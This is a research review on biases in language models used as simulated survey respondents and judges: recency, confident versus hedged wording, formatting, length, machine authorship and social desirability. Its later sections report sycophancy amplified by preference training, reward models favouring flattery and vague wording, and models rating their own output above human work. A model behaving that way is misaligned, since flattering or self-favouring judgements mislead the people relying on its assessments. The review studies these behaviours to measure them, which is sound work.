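A language model has no information about events after its training cutoff, the date its training data end, unless the prompt describes them or it can search the web. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) compared models' answers to legal questions about dates before and after October 2014. Models did significantly better on the more recent dates only when they could search the web, so the advantage probably came from the pages they found. Greater accuracy about recent law also does not show that a model favours it.

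### Evidence from simulated surveys

Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) report a "recency bias" in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in LLM Survey Responses*, but they use the term for a response-order effect. In about 167,000 simulated interviews using World Values Survey questions, the nine models they tested favoured whichever answer option came last. The study varied the wording of questions and the arrangement of answers, not how recent the topics were, so it provides no evidence on whether simulated respondents favour recent topics.

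Models do not favour the last position in every task. In *The Silent Judge*, GPT-4o chose the first story in 69% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 75%, averaged over both assignments of the 2025 and 1950 labels. The texts always appeared in the same order, so the first stories may just have been better. Swapping only the labels kept this tendency from affecting the comparison between the two dates.

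Giarimpampa and colleagues had seven models simulate the yearly surveys that the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, conducts among staff who monitor networks for attacks. The surveys covered 2017 to 2025, except 2020. Human answers shifted over the years, but the models gave much the same answers throughout. Their agreement with the human results was low in every year and did not change noticeably at their training cutoffs. If the models had projected recent attitudes onto every year, they should have matched the latest surveys best.

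This experiment may be flawed. According to the paper, the researchers asked for answers that reflected each survey year, but the printed prompt template does not mention a year. If the prompts given to the models also omitted it, we would expect the answers to stay the same. The surveys also asked about working practices and tools, so even if the models' answers clearly failed to change with the years, that would not show how the models rate topical ideas.

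Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people, has published more evidence on unfamiliar questions. *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2025) compared models' answers with those of 1,500 American adults. The best set-up came within one percentage point of the real answers on voting intentions for Congress, which pollsters ask about constantly. Even with the most information about each person, the simulation was off by 11.3 points on whether to deport most undocumented immigrants or offer them legal status. The researchers conclude that models can approximate answers to the most common poll questions but fail on most novel ones.

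A question can be new to pollsters even if its subject is old, as immigration is, so this is not necessarily the opposite of a recency effect, as it first appears. Morris and Leff (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, used GPT-5.2 to simulate a survey of 2,000 adults. The average error was 12.1 points for politics and 23.4 for health care. It was only 3.8 points for interest in visiting a hypothetical "Trump Land" theme park, which pollsters are unlikely to have asked about before. For a very topical question, whether workers who are skilled with AI face less risk of losing their jobs, it was 29 points. The model was given each simulated person's vote, which helps a great deal in predicting interest in a Trump theme park but very little in predicting views on AI and jobs.

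Verasight's report of June 2026 fits this explanation. Its largest error, 12.8 points, was on how much people had heard about the American strike on Venezuela in January, which happened after the model's training. But the simulation was off by only 4.6 points on whether military operations against Iran were a good use of taxpayers' money, and by 8.8 points on statehood for Washington, DC, a much older issue. When Verasight added current news to the prompts, most answers got worse, because the simulated people all moved towards the national picture in the news and lost their individual differences.

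The reports don't give the direction of these errors, so they show that models are often inaccurate about unfamiliar questions, but not whether models rate topical subjects too highly.

### Training cutoffs and older favourites

When models have to name works themselves, they often favour older ones. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed almost 64,000 citation sentences from 1,746 papers from language-technology conferences in 2025. Six models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote a replacement for each sentence and had to cite as many papers as the original. The models cited older papers than people did. The difference was largest, at 1.6 to 3.3 years, in sentences that contrast a paper with competing work, where people usually cite their most recent sources. For most kinds of citation, the models also preferred more frequently cited papers.

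Training cutoffs account for some of this. The conference papers appeared after the cutoffs of all six models, so the models could not have known the latest competing work. But Liu and colleagues found the same pattern among cited papers that were old enough for every model to know. Fame is a plausible reason, since older papers have had more time to collect citations and appear in training data. However, the researchers had to leave out of the comparison the citations they could not match to a publication record, between 18% and 61% of the total depending on the model.

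*Collaborative Retrieval for Large Language Model-based Conversational Recommender Systems* (2025) similarly reports that film recommendations were less accurate in conversations where the right answers included a more recent film. However, a model has to recall a film to recommend it, and famous old films are easy to recall. A synthetic respondent rates an item that is already in the prompt.

An out-of-date model can still have a recency effect, favouring topics that were current in its training data but may no longer be when the survey takes place. For example, a foundation might survey people about funding proposals in December 2026 and simulate the same survey with a model whose training data end in late 2025.

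| Subject of the proposals | Human mean | Synthetic mean | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar for decades | 3.4 | 3.6 | +0.2 |
| Prominent shortly before the cutoff | 3.4 | 4.1 | +0.7 |
| In the news only since the cutoff | 3.7 | 3.8 | +0.1 |

Comparing the newest subjects with the oldest would give a recency effect of −0.1, suggesting that the model is slightly biased against recent topics, and would miss the half-point advantage for subjects that were prominent in 2025. Treating everything since 2020 as recent would mix the two newer groups and give a small positive effect. Researchers therefore need to sort topics by when they became prominent relative to the model's cutoff, as well as by their age on the day of the survey.

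### How to test for a preference for recent topics

A direct test would use items that are as similar as possible except in how recent their topic is. One proposal might ask for money to reduce lead in old water pipes, and another for money to reduce a contaminant that has been in the news this month. Both would affect the same number of people, cost the same, cite equally strong evidence and use almost the same wording. People and synthetic respondents would rate them in the same week, because public interest can fade quickly. The recency effect is then how much higher synthetic respondents rate the topical proposal than the other one, minus the same difference in people's ratings.

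To separate the effect of a proposal's topic from the effect of its date label, the researchers could show each proposal to some respondents without a date, to others with an old date and to the rest with a recent one. The proposals should also describe any relevant news from after the model's cutoff. Otherwise, a low rating might only mean that the model lacked information about why the topic mattered.

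The test would need many subjects. No two are perfectly matched, and a model may overrate one old subject and underrate another for reasons unrelated to age. Suppose the gaps within each age group have a standard deviation of 0.4 points. With ten subjects per group, the difference between two groups has a standard error of 0.18, so a recency effect of 0.2 would be hard to distinguish from chance. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 63 subjects per group. Adding more respondents for the same ten subjects would not help.

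Another approach is to compare two versions of a model with different training cutoffs. Suppose a subject became prominent in early 2026, after the older version's cutoff but before the newer one's. Both versions and a group of people rate the same proposals on this and other subjects. If the newer version is more generous in general, all its ratings will be higher, but if prominence in the training data matters, they will rise more for the newly prominent subject than for the others. The subjects do not have to be equally important, because each one's ratings are compared across versions. The human ratings are still necessary because the newer version may simply be better informed, in which case a rise would bring its rating closer to the human one. A rise to well above the human rating would be evidence of a recency effect.

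## Do simulated respondents reward polished wording over substance?

Wording affects the ratings language models give, but how much depends on what "polished" means. In the largest experiment, six models gave lower ratings to research papers full of cautious phrases but hardly distinguished between native-like and non-native-like English. In smaller studies, several models rated formatted or machine-written text higher than people did. Most studies cannot show whether models reward good writing more than people do, because people rarely rated both the polished and unpolished versions of the same text.

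These studies tested LLM judges, some acting as conference reviewers, and none compared personas. "Polish" also combines at least four features. A sentence from an invented council report can serve as an example: "The new bus lane cut the journey by four minutes."

| Feature | Changed sentence |
|---|---|
| Fluency | By the new bus lane, the journey has become four minutes less. |
| Elaboration | The new bus lane cut the journey by four minutes, a saving that passengers will notice every morning. |
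| Confidence | The new bus lane appears to have cut the journey by perhaps four minutes. |
| Machine authorship | Any of these sentences, if a language model wrote it |

When a language model "improves" a text, it usually changes several features at once, so we can't tell from a higher rating which change caused it.

### Confident and cautious versions of the same papers

*Style over Substance?* separates two of the features, confidence and fluency. The researchers drew 12 accepted and 12 rejected papers from each of the 21 subject areas of the 2026 ICLR conference, 504 in all. They then had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 rewrite every paper in four ways, one section at a time.

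The high-confidence version had more boosters (words such as "clearly" and "demonstrates" that express certainty) and fewer hedges (such as "may" and "suggests"). The low-confidence version had the reverse. The other two versions imitated the academic English of native and non-native speakers. Claude had instructions to leave all claims, numbers, citations and technical terms unchanged and to keep the length about the same. Six models reviewed the originals and each version separately, giving each an overall rating from 1 to 10.

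| Reviewing model | Original | High confidence | Low confidence | Native-like | Non-native-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.55 | 3.62 | 3.48 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.68 | 4.58 | 4.17 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5.29 | 4.74 | 4.52 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 7.12 | 7.24 | 6.73 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 8.02 | 8.02 | 7.71 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| GLM 4.7 | 6.28 | 6.12 | 5.34 | 6.2 | 6.1 |

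All six models rated the confident versions higher than the cautious ones on average, by between 0.14 points (GPT-5.5) and 0.78 points (GLM 4.7). By comparison, GPT-5 rated accepted papers only 0.9 points higher than rejected ones in the study by Fichtl and colleagues. The preference for confident versions was statistically significant for every model and appeared among both accepted and rejected papers.

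Some of these differences would have changed whether a paper was accepted, which the researchers defined as a rating of 5 or more. Claude accepted the confident version but not the cautious one for 21.0% of the papers, and did the reverse for 2.8%. For Gemini, the figures were 15.1% and 10.1%. Many of Gemini's reversals must be due to chance, because its ratings of the same paper had a standard deviation of 1.24 points between runs.

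All six models also gave the confident versions better scores for soundness, significance and evidence, although the methods and results were supposed to be the same. Three also gave them better scores for clarity.

### A reward for confidence or a penalty for caution?

The paper's figures fit a penalty for caution better than they fit the abstract's conclusion that the models reward confident rhetoric. All six models rated the cautious versions significantly lower than the originals. Only GPT-5.5 and Gemma rated the confident versions significantly higher than the originals, by 0.07 and 0.12 points, while Claude and Gemini rated them significantly lower.

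However, the originals are not an ideal baseline. Gemini rated every kind of rewrite at least half a point below the original, so something about the rewriting itself lowered its ratings. One possible cause is that the rewriting instructions also called for removing all references to appendices. None of the reviewing models saw any appendix, but a paper that refers to one for further details may look more complete.

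The native-like and non-native-like versions make a better baseline because they went through the same process and used hedges and boosters about as often as the originals. Compared with the average of these two, the confident versions scored less than 0.1 points higher with every model, while the cautious versions scored between 0.1 and 0.8 points lower. Nearly all of the difference between the confident and cautious versions therefore comes from the cautious versions' lower scores.

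The reason may be that the two rewrites were of very different strength.

| Version | Hedges per 1,000 words | Boosters per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| High confidence | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Low confidence | 13.6 | 0.7 |

The cautious rewrite added about 12 hedges per 1,000 words, but the confident rewrite removed only 0.7 because the papers had so few hedges to begin with. If each hedge lowers a paper's score by the same amount, removing 0.7 would raise the score by roughly 0.02 points, about a seventeenth of the drop from adding 12. That is too small to detect in these data. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a writer who hedges a lot, as many students do in essays, would gain from stopping.

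The researchers tried to separate hedges from boosters in a further test with GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini. A program with word lists and simple rules edited the existing rewrites:

- It added hedges to the confident versions, up to 7.0 per 1,000 words. Ratings fell with all three models. Claude, for example, rated the hedged text lower for 39% of the papers and higher for 6%.
- It removed most of the boosters that the confident rewrite had added. Only Claude's ratings fell significantly.
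- It added boosters to the cautious versions. Ratings fell with all three models.

The last result is hard to reconcile with a general reward for confident words, but it may partly reflect clumsy sentences. A program that inserts words by rule can easily produce phrases that read badly, such as "clearly may suggest", and both kinds of insertion lowered the ratings, while deletion made little difference. The main comparison doesn't have this weakness, because Claude Opus 5 wrote the cautious versions as fluent prose.

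### Does caution change the claim?

A critic could object that "this method may improve accuracy" is a weaker claim than "this method improves accuracy", so a reviewer who rates the weaker claim lower would be responding to substance. For example, in one of the paper's sample rewrites, the researchers "attempt to assess" two properties of their texts, whereas in the original they evaluate them. A reader of the cautious version might reasonably wonder whether the attempt succeeded.

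The researchers' answer relies partly on their instructions, which told Claude to preserve the strength and scope of every scientific claim and to leave descriptions of earlier work exactly as certain as before. They also checked the results:

- They compared passages of each rewrite with the original by means of embeddings. The cautious versions had an average similarity of 0.998, where 1 is the maximum.
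- They counted unchanged sentences. In the cautious versions, 72% of the matched sentences were identical to the original.
- They ran AlignScore, a program that estimates whether two texts agree on the facts. The cautious versions scored 0.895, the lowest of the four kinds of rewrite. When the researchers deleted all hedges and boosters before the comparison, the score rose to 0.935. They conclude that the program is sensitive to these words and that the content is largely intact.

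These checks make it unlikely that Claude dropped results or invented new ones, but they are less convincing as an answer to the objection. Embeddings mostly detect a shared subject, so they are a crude test here. Even with hedges and boosters removed, the cautious versions had the lowest AlignScore, 0.935, compared with 0.960 to 0.980 for the others. Deleting the hedges before comparing the texts also removes the words in dispute.

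For a simulated survey, the dispute matters less, because a model that rates the cautious version 0.4 points lower is accurate if human reviewers would do the same. *Style over Substance?* can't show whether they would, because its human reviewers rated only the originals. But it cites psychological research on how confident wording makes scientific claims seem more credible to people, so human reviewers would probably also rate the cautious version somewhat lower.

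### Native-like and non-native-like English

The two proficiency versions received almost the same overall ratings. Five of the six models slightly more often rated the native-like version higher, and Claude did the opposite. None of these preferences was statistically significant. Four models gave the native-like version better marks for clarity, but this did not carry over to the overall rating.

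Confidence mattered more than proficiency when the two conflicted. For 126 of the papers, the researchers also created versions that combined both features. All six models favoured confident papers in non-native-like English over cautious papers in native-like English, and the preference was significant in four.

However, the proficiency rewrites were subtle. Both versions were grammatical and fit for publication, and they differed mainly in how varied their vocabulary and sentence structure were. The result therefore does not extend to the clumsy writing in many survey items, such as product ideas that employees typed in a hurry.

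To check that the models could detect such a subtle difference, the researchers told them to give substantial weight to linguistic style. GPT-5.5 then favoured the native-like version 6.8 times as often as the non-native-like one, Claude 4.3 times and Gemini 2.2 times. The models could evidently detect the difference but did not use it under the normal instructions. In a simulated survey, a persona might work like such an instruction. A model told to answer as an English teacher, for example, could start to reward style even if the prompt never mentions it.

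Human reviewers do seem to react to proficiency. *Style over Substance?* summarises three studies:

- Politzer-Ahles, Girolamo and Ghali (2020) showed reviewers the same scientific content in native-like and non-native-like English. The non-native-like version received lower ratings. They call the evidence preliminary, and they tested only abstracts.
- Saposnik and colleagues (2014) examined submissions to the medical journal *Stroke*. Papers from countries where English is not the main language received lower priority scores and were less likely to get in, even after adjustment for other factors. A country is only a rough stand-in for the quality of the English, though.
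- Sayegh and colleagues (2024) found a modest link between writing style and reviewers' recommendations in a simulated peer review.

If people mark down non-native-like English and models do not, the articulation effect for this feature would be negative. The models would be fairer than human reviewers but would simulate them badly. This is untested, because nobody has shown people and models the same pair of versions.

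### Longer answers and formatted answers

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested how length and formatting affect the choices of five models from 2024 and 2025 when they judge pairs of answers. The length test used 50 pairs, each with a short answer and a version almost three times as long that added detail but no new facts. In the formatting test, one answer was in plain prose and the other had the same content in markdown, a notation for headings, bullet points and bold type. Each figure below is the share of pairs in which the model chose the longer or formatted answer minus the share in which it chose the other.

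| Judge | Longer answer | Formatted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Llama and the two Gemini models favoured padding. Soumik describes Claude as preferring concise answers, but its score of −0.12 over only 50 pairs could easily be chance. Another 25 pairs each contained a full answer and the same answer cut to about 40% of its length. All five judges chose the full answer in at least 88% of these pairs, so they recognised missing content.

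No people judged the length pairs, so it is unclear whether these three models like padding more than people do.

In the formatting test, two human annotators also judged 30 of the pairs and chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average. On the same pairs, GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time and the other four model judges between 73% and 97%. This experiment comes closest of any in this section to measuring an articulation effect, because people and models saw both versions of the same content, but it is very small. With only 60 human choices, the margin of error is at least 12 percentage points, and each model's figure is based on just 30 pairs. The model at 97% almost certainly prefers formatting more than people do, but the one at 73% may not.

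Formatting, though not strictly wording, could easily distort a simulated survey. If a company describes one product idea in a paragraph and another in bullet points, several of these models might prefer the second for its formatting alone. Making the judges reason step by step before choosing reduced the formatting score from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude, leaving most of it in place.

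There is some contrary evidence on length. *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (Mohanty, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) used an open-weight OpenAI model to rate answers to chemistry questions from 1 to 7. It compared models with different writing styles and found that ratings did not rise steadily with length, and that wordy answers were not rated higher.

This is evidence against a length bonus large enough to override everything else, but only weak evidence against a smaller one. If the wordiest model also makes the most mistakes, the judge might take off half a point for the mistakes and add half a point for the length, and length would seem not to matter. The expanded pairs in Soumik's test avoid this problem because both answers contain the same facts.

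### Research papers by a language model

The fourth feature, machine authorship, is the hardest to isolate because machine-written text usually also differs from human-written text in its ideas, length and tone.

*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 100 human-written ICLR submissions with machine-written papers. For each submission, a system built on two DeepSeek models wrote a competing paper from the same keywords. DeepSeek-R1 then reviewed all the papers on a scale from 1 to 10, giving the machine-written ones an average of 6.21 and the human-written ones 5.94. Within pairs, the machine-written paper scored higher in 66% of cases and the human-written one in 26%. Machine-written papers also scored higher when GPT-4o, Qwen3 or Gemini 2.5 reviewed them, so the result was not just a model favouring its own output.

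The comparison is weak evidence about wording, because the papers differed in content. The system predicted its experimental results instead of running the experiments, so it could report more impressive findings than a researcher limited to real results. Reviewers may have rewarded those findings more than the prose.

Li and colleagues asked human annotators to compare the 15 pairs in which the model most strongly favoured the machine-written paper. The annotators judged the human-written paper to be better in 56.7% of cases and the machine-written paper in 33.3%. People and the model are most likely to disagree in such extreme cases, so the gap between their preferences is probably smaller across all 100 pairs.

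A second experiment by the same group comes closer to holding the substance constant. A language model polished human-written papers paragraph by paragraph, which was meant to change the phrasing but not the content. The average rating rose from 5.69 before polishing to 5.94 once the model had polished 40% of the text, just below the 6 that the simulated conference required for acceptance.

These papers started below 5.94, the average of all 100 human-written papers. If the researchers chose them because of their low scores, part of the increase could be luck, since papers with unusually harsh first reviews tend to do better in a second round. But scores rose with the share of text the model had polished, which luck would not explain.

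The polishing experiment links the two kinds of evidence. It starts from human research, so invented results cannot explain the higher scores, and polishing made the papers more similar to machine-written ones in most of the measured features. The experiment still does not separate machine authorship from fluency, because a human editor might have raised the scores just as much.

Nor do we know whether 0.25 points is too much. Li and colleagues report no human ratings of the polished versions, which people might also have preferred, as readers did in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*

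The machine-written papers were shorter than the human ones, so length does not explain the preference for them. Different words made up 43% of the text in the machine-written papers and 26% in the human ones. This gap may partly reflect length rather than a richer vocabulary, because any writer repeats common words more often as a text gets longer.

Tone may matter as well. Human-written papers with more negative keywords in the abstract, on subjects such as risks, bias and attacks, received lower ratings. Machine-written papers, which treated such subjects in a consistently positive tone, received higher ratings when they had more of these words. Li and colleagues suspect that the model penalises a negative framing. But the papers covered different subjects, so differences in the research itself could also explain these correlations.

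### Feedback by teaching assistants and a model

In some studies, people rated the same texts as the model. Chen, Haldar and colleagues (2026), in *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*, collected comments on 90 answers by students in an introductory programming course. Nine teaching assistants wrote 270 of the comments and OpenAI's o1 wrote 90. Three researchers, who did not know who had written which comment, rated all of them on five criteria, for a total of 0 to 10 points. One criterion was whether the comment identified a mistake without giving away the solution. Then o1 rated the same comments with the same criteria.

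The human raters gave o1's comments an average of 8.50 and the assistants' comments 7.91, so a simulated teacher who preferred o1's comments by about 0.6 points would agree with them. But o1 exaggerated the difference by rating its own comments significantly higher than the human raters did, and the assistants' comments significantly lower.

The ratings of individual assistants make it less likely that o1 simply rewarded longer comments, although o1's own comments averaged 61 words and the assistants' only 35. The best assistant wrote 65 words per comment and earned 9.63 points from the human raters, while another wrote 22 words and earned 7.03. Yet o1 rated the two about equally. If it had simply rewarded length, it should have rated the first assistant much higher.

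Another possible explanation, unrelated to authorship, is that o1 applied the criteria more literally than the human raters did. The raters practised on 60 comments and discussed their disagreements, whereas o1 had only the written criteria. A literal reading would favour o1's comments because they followed similar written guidelines closely, while some of the assistants largely ignored theirs. To test this, the researchers would need pairs of comments that give the same advice, one in an assistant's words and one in o1's.

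### What happens when only the idea remains

In *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality*, Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues (2026) tried to remove elaboration from the comparison. They used a standard creativity test in which people list unusual uses for an everyday object, here a shoe or a fork. Eighty-one Italian students produced 1,265 ideas and GPT-4o produced 3,548. Two trained people rated the originality of each idea from 1 to 5 without knowing where it came from.

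Three automatic raters assessed the same ideas. Two of them, OCSAI and CLAUS, are language models that other researchers had trained on large collections of human originality ratings. The third was GPT-4o, which was given the same instructions as the human raters. Domanti and colleagues then shortened each answer to its core idea and had the automatic raters assess it again.

They report that all three systems rated GPT-4o's full answers as more original than the students', but that this preference disappeared or reversed for the core ideas. The reversal is partly a product of how they grouped the students. They split them into a more creative and a less creative half according to each rater's own scores and compared GPT-4o with each half. The top half of any group looks strong when the same scores decide who belongs to it. Averaging the two halves gives a rough comparison with all the students:

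| Rater | GPT-4o's lead, full answers | GPT-4o's lead, core ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Trained people | −0.05 | not rated |
| OCSAI | +0.21 | +0.14 |
| CLAUS | +0.29 | about 0 |
| GPT-4o | +0.77 | −0.35 |

People and models rated the same full answers. People found GPT-4o's ideas about as original as the students', while GPT-4o rated its own ideas 0.77 points higher than the students'. GPT-4o's use of a wider range of the scale cannot explain this gap, because people's ratings showed almost no difference to magnify.

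Elaboration explains much of GPT-4o's preference for its own ideas. Its average rating for them fell from 3.49 to 2.06 when only the core of each idea remained, while its averages for the two groups of students fell by only about 0.3. When CLAUS was the rater, the lead of GPT-4o's ideas disappeared, but with OCSAI about two thirds of it remained. Two earlier studies that Domanti and colleagues discuss also reached different results for OCSAI. In one, controlling for length greatly reduced its preference for answers written with ChatGPT's help. In the other, it still preferred machine-written ideas after the researchers had reduced them to their core.

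Trimming may also remove originality itself. One student suggested using a fork as a bridge for ants in an anthill. Cutting this to "bridge" would remove most of the cleverness. The human raters assessed only the full answers, so it is impossible to know whether they would have lowered their ratings of the trimmed ideas as much as GPT-4o did.

The study also shows that training on human ratings is not a complete safeguard. OCSAI and CLAUS favoured machine-written answers when the trained human raters did not, even though both systems had learned from tens of thousands of human ratings. Earlier work had tested such systems mostly on ideas by people, where a preference for machine-written text would not show up.

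### Contest essays and their readers

The clearest evidence against a strong articulation effect comes from philosophybear's blog post *I've Solved Content Discovery!*. In it, two Claude models scored 57 essays from a review contest on the blog Astral Codex Ten, whose readers had already rated them. Each model read the essays in pairs and scored both from 0 to 10, and every essay appeared in ten pairs. The models' average ranking correlated at 0.76 with the readers' ranking. Four of the readers' top five essays were also in the models' top five.

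The blogger then checked whether features of the prose, including sentence length, readability and variety of vocabulary, might explain the ratings. Almost none was related to the readers' ratings, the models' ratings or the difference between the two. There were hints that the models gave slightly higher ratings to prose with common words and slightly lower ratings to prose with connectives such as "therefore", and that emotional language was linked more strongly to high ratings from readers than from the models. With so many comparisons, a few such results would appear by chance, and the blogger presents them only as ideas for further research.

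This test is useful because readers and models rated the same essays, and it measured the gap between their ratings. If the models' ratings had depended mainly on smooth prose and the readers' mainly on ideas, the two rankings could hardly have agreed so well. But the test could have missed a moderate articulation effect. With 57 essays, a study would miss a true correlation of 0.3 between a prose feature and the gap more than a third of the time. Readability formulas also count words and syllables, so they don't capture confidence, elegance or whether a text sounds machine-written. And since people who enter writing contests mostly write well, the sample probably contained few essays with strong ideas in clumsy prose, where readers and models would be most likely to disagree.

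## Where do these biases come from?

A bias can enter a simulated survey at several stages. Developers first train a base model to continue text from a vast collection (pretraining). Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. It usually begins with instruction tuning, where the model learns to imitate good example answers. In preference training, which follows, the model learns to produce the kind of answer people preferred when comparing two. The researcher running the survey then adds a persona prompt. An apparent bias may also be accurate, because real respondents have it too.

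| Possible source | Prediction | Comparison that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | The base model already has the bias, especially on subjects that people write about often and warmly | Base model against people |
| Post-training | The bias appears or grows after pretraining | Base model against its post-trained version |
| Persona prompt | The bias changes when the persona does | Same model with and without a persona |
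| Human bias | People show the same tendency, so there is no rating gap | Model's tendency against that of the people it simulates |

A persona may trigger a stereotype, which would produce errors specific to that persona. It may instead contain too little information to override the model's defaults, which would leave an inherited bias in place.

### Socially desirable answers

People often describe themselves as more sociable and less anxious than they are, a tendency survey researchers call social desirability bias. A model with a similar bias might also rate essays or products too favorably.

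Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave several models a 100-question personality test and varied the number of questions in each prompt. When GPT-4 was given 20 questions at once instead of one, its average agreeableness score rose from 3.64 to 4.41 out of 5, and its average neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02. Across five traits, scores moved towards the desirable end by an average of 1.20 standard deviations of human scores. Larger and newer models shifted more. The models probably shifted because they recognised the test. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a personality test had about the same effect as giving it five questions together.

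A tendency to agree with statements could produce some of this shift. When the researchers reversed the wording of all the questions, GPT-4's shift fell from 1.22 to 0.54 standard deviations, so this tendency can't explain all of it.

However, the experiment compares each model with itself, and people normally see the whole questionnaire, so it does not show whether the models' final scores were more favourable than people's. GPT-4's averages were also fairly close to the midpoint of 3 when each prompt contained one question, so part of the shift may be a move away from central tendency.

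In later experiments, researchers told models to make a good impression. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, gave nine models 50 invented personas with known personalities. On rating scales, the instruction caused large shifts towards desirable answers. The shifts were much smaller when the models had to choose between two statements that were about equally desirable. *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (2026) reports similar shifts in most of the seven models it tested on questions about traits such as narcissism. Shifts produced by instruction may be larger than those in an ordinary survey.

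In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) simulated 5,441 participants in an American election survey. They measured how much more the synthetic answers leaned towards the socially desirable option than the human answers did, on a scale from −1 to 1. Over nine questions, the average gap was 0.22 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.12 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.19 for GPT-4.1-mini.

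The researchers also tried remedies that work on people. Asking in more neutral words what "this respondent" would think narrowed the gap with human answers for the small Llama model and probably for GPT-4.1-mini, but not for the large Llama model. Reversing the questions had inconsistent effects. Promising that nobody would judge the answers, which should make people more candid, moved GPT-4.1-mini's answers further from the human ones. The models' bias may therefore have a different cause from people's.

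On all nine questions, the desirable answer was also the more left-wing one, so the gap could reflect a political lean. The left and right differed only weakly on two of the questions, about drug addiction and gender roles. GPT-4.1-mini and the large Llama model chose the desirable answer too often on drug addiction but not noticeably on gender roles.

### Before and after post-training

All three of those models had gone through post-training, so the study can't show when the lean arose. *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared models before and after post-training, using 406 questions from four social-science datasets with human answers. Every post-trained model in the main test leaned towards socially approved answers, and all but one leaned towards avoiding harm. On other dimensions, such as optimism about fairness,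 the average lean was small or absent.

They also tested the base versions of five sizes of Qwen2.5. Instruction tuning increased the lean at four sizes, most in the largest model, and slightly reduced it at the fifth. This is the best evidence that post-training causes a kind of positivity, but it covers only one model family and only questions about values. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with ratings of essays or products.

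Li and colleagues also varied the persona. Three models were most biased when they answered as themselves, less biased when they played a person, and least biased when they predicted which option that person would choose, but their bias stayed above the human level in all three cases. When the researchers rewrote the personas to be selfish, antisocial and tolerant of harm, the models still did not fall below the human average on social approval, helpfulness or harm avoidance. These results fit the idea of an inherited bias that a persona can weaken but not remove. The consumer surveys by Maier and colleagues, in which removing the personas raised the ratings, also fit this idea.

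Instruction tuning also makes answers more uniform. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) followed Llama 3.1 70B through the post-training that produced Tulu 3. On six World Values Survey questions in twelve countries, the standard deviation of the base model's answers was 1.22 times that of people's answers. Instruction tuning reduced the ratio to 0.59, and preference training raised it only to 0.64. The share of correct individual predictions barely changed, from 50.3% to 51.2%. If the same happens with ratings, instruction tuning could produce the central tendency that sometimes looks like generosity.

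Post-training also seems to make personas more stereotyped. In *Emulate or Estimate?* by Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), three base models and their post-trained versions answered 59 questions about the economy as members of groups such as Republicans or people with high incomes. Differences between groups were about twice as large in the post-trained versions' answers as in real people's answers, and about 70% as large in the base models' answers. In all three pairs, the base model's overall answers were also closer to people's than the post-trained version's were.

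*SimBench* (2025) found that base models are more accurate than instruction-tuned models on questions that divide people, but less accurate on questions where people largely agree.

### How preference training could magnify a small bias

During preference training, a second model, the reward model, usually stands in for the people who compare answers. It gives each answer a score, and the main model learns to produce answers with high scores without straying too far from its earlier behaviour. In the standard mathematical description, the ideal result is

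new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β),

where β controls how strongly the training holds the model back. Suppose a model writes favourable and unfavourable comments on essays equally often, and the reward model scores favourable ones 0.4 points higher. With β = 0.5, the odds of a favourable comment become e^0.8, or about 2.2 to 1. The share of favourable comments rises from 50% to 69%, although the essays are the same.

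*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses this mechanism for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's beliefs. It shows that whether training makes a model more or less sycophantic depends on how agreement correlates with reward among the answers the model gave before training. It also shows when a bias in people's choices creates this correlation. A survey prompt normally contains no belief to agree with, so the theory applies to ratings only if reward models also favour generous ratings.

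There is direct evidence that reward models and people prefer different wording. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of answers in which one version had more of a particular feature: length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. On average, these features correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's choices, but at −0.12 with people's.

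The researchers then looked for the cause in the reward models' training data. When only one of two answers contained a list, people had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. In ordinary answers, jargon may accompany real expertise, so a reward model can learn to reward it even where it adds nothing. The models' preference for lists mostly matched people's preferences in the test pairs. Their preferences differed most from people's on jargon and vagueness.

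Bharadwaj and colleagues also retrained the reward models with extra examples in which the exaggerated version lost. This reduced the average difference between the models' and people's preference rates from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Preference data can evidently change this bias, though the experiment does not prove that the original data caused all of it.

Preference training can make text more neutral rather than more positive. *Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (2026) reports that it weakened the sentiment of summaries by 25% to 40%, depending on the method. Some biases also arise before preference training. *Aligning to What?* (2025) found that covert biases were already present after pretraining and that preference training hardly affected them.

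### Do models reproduce human response biases?

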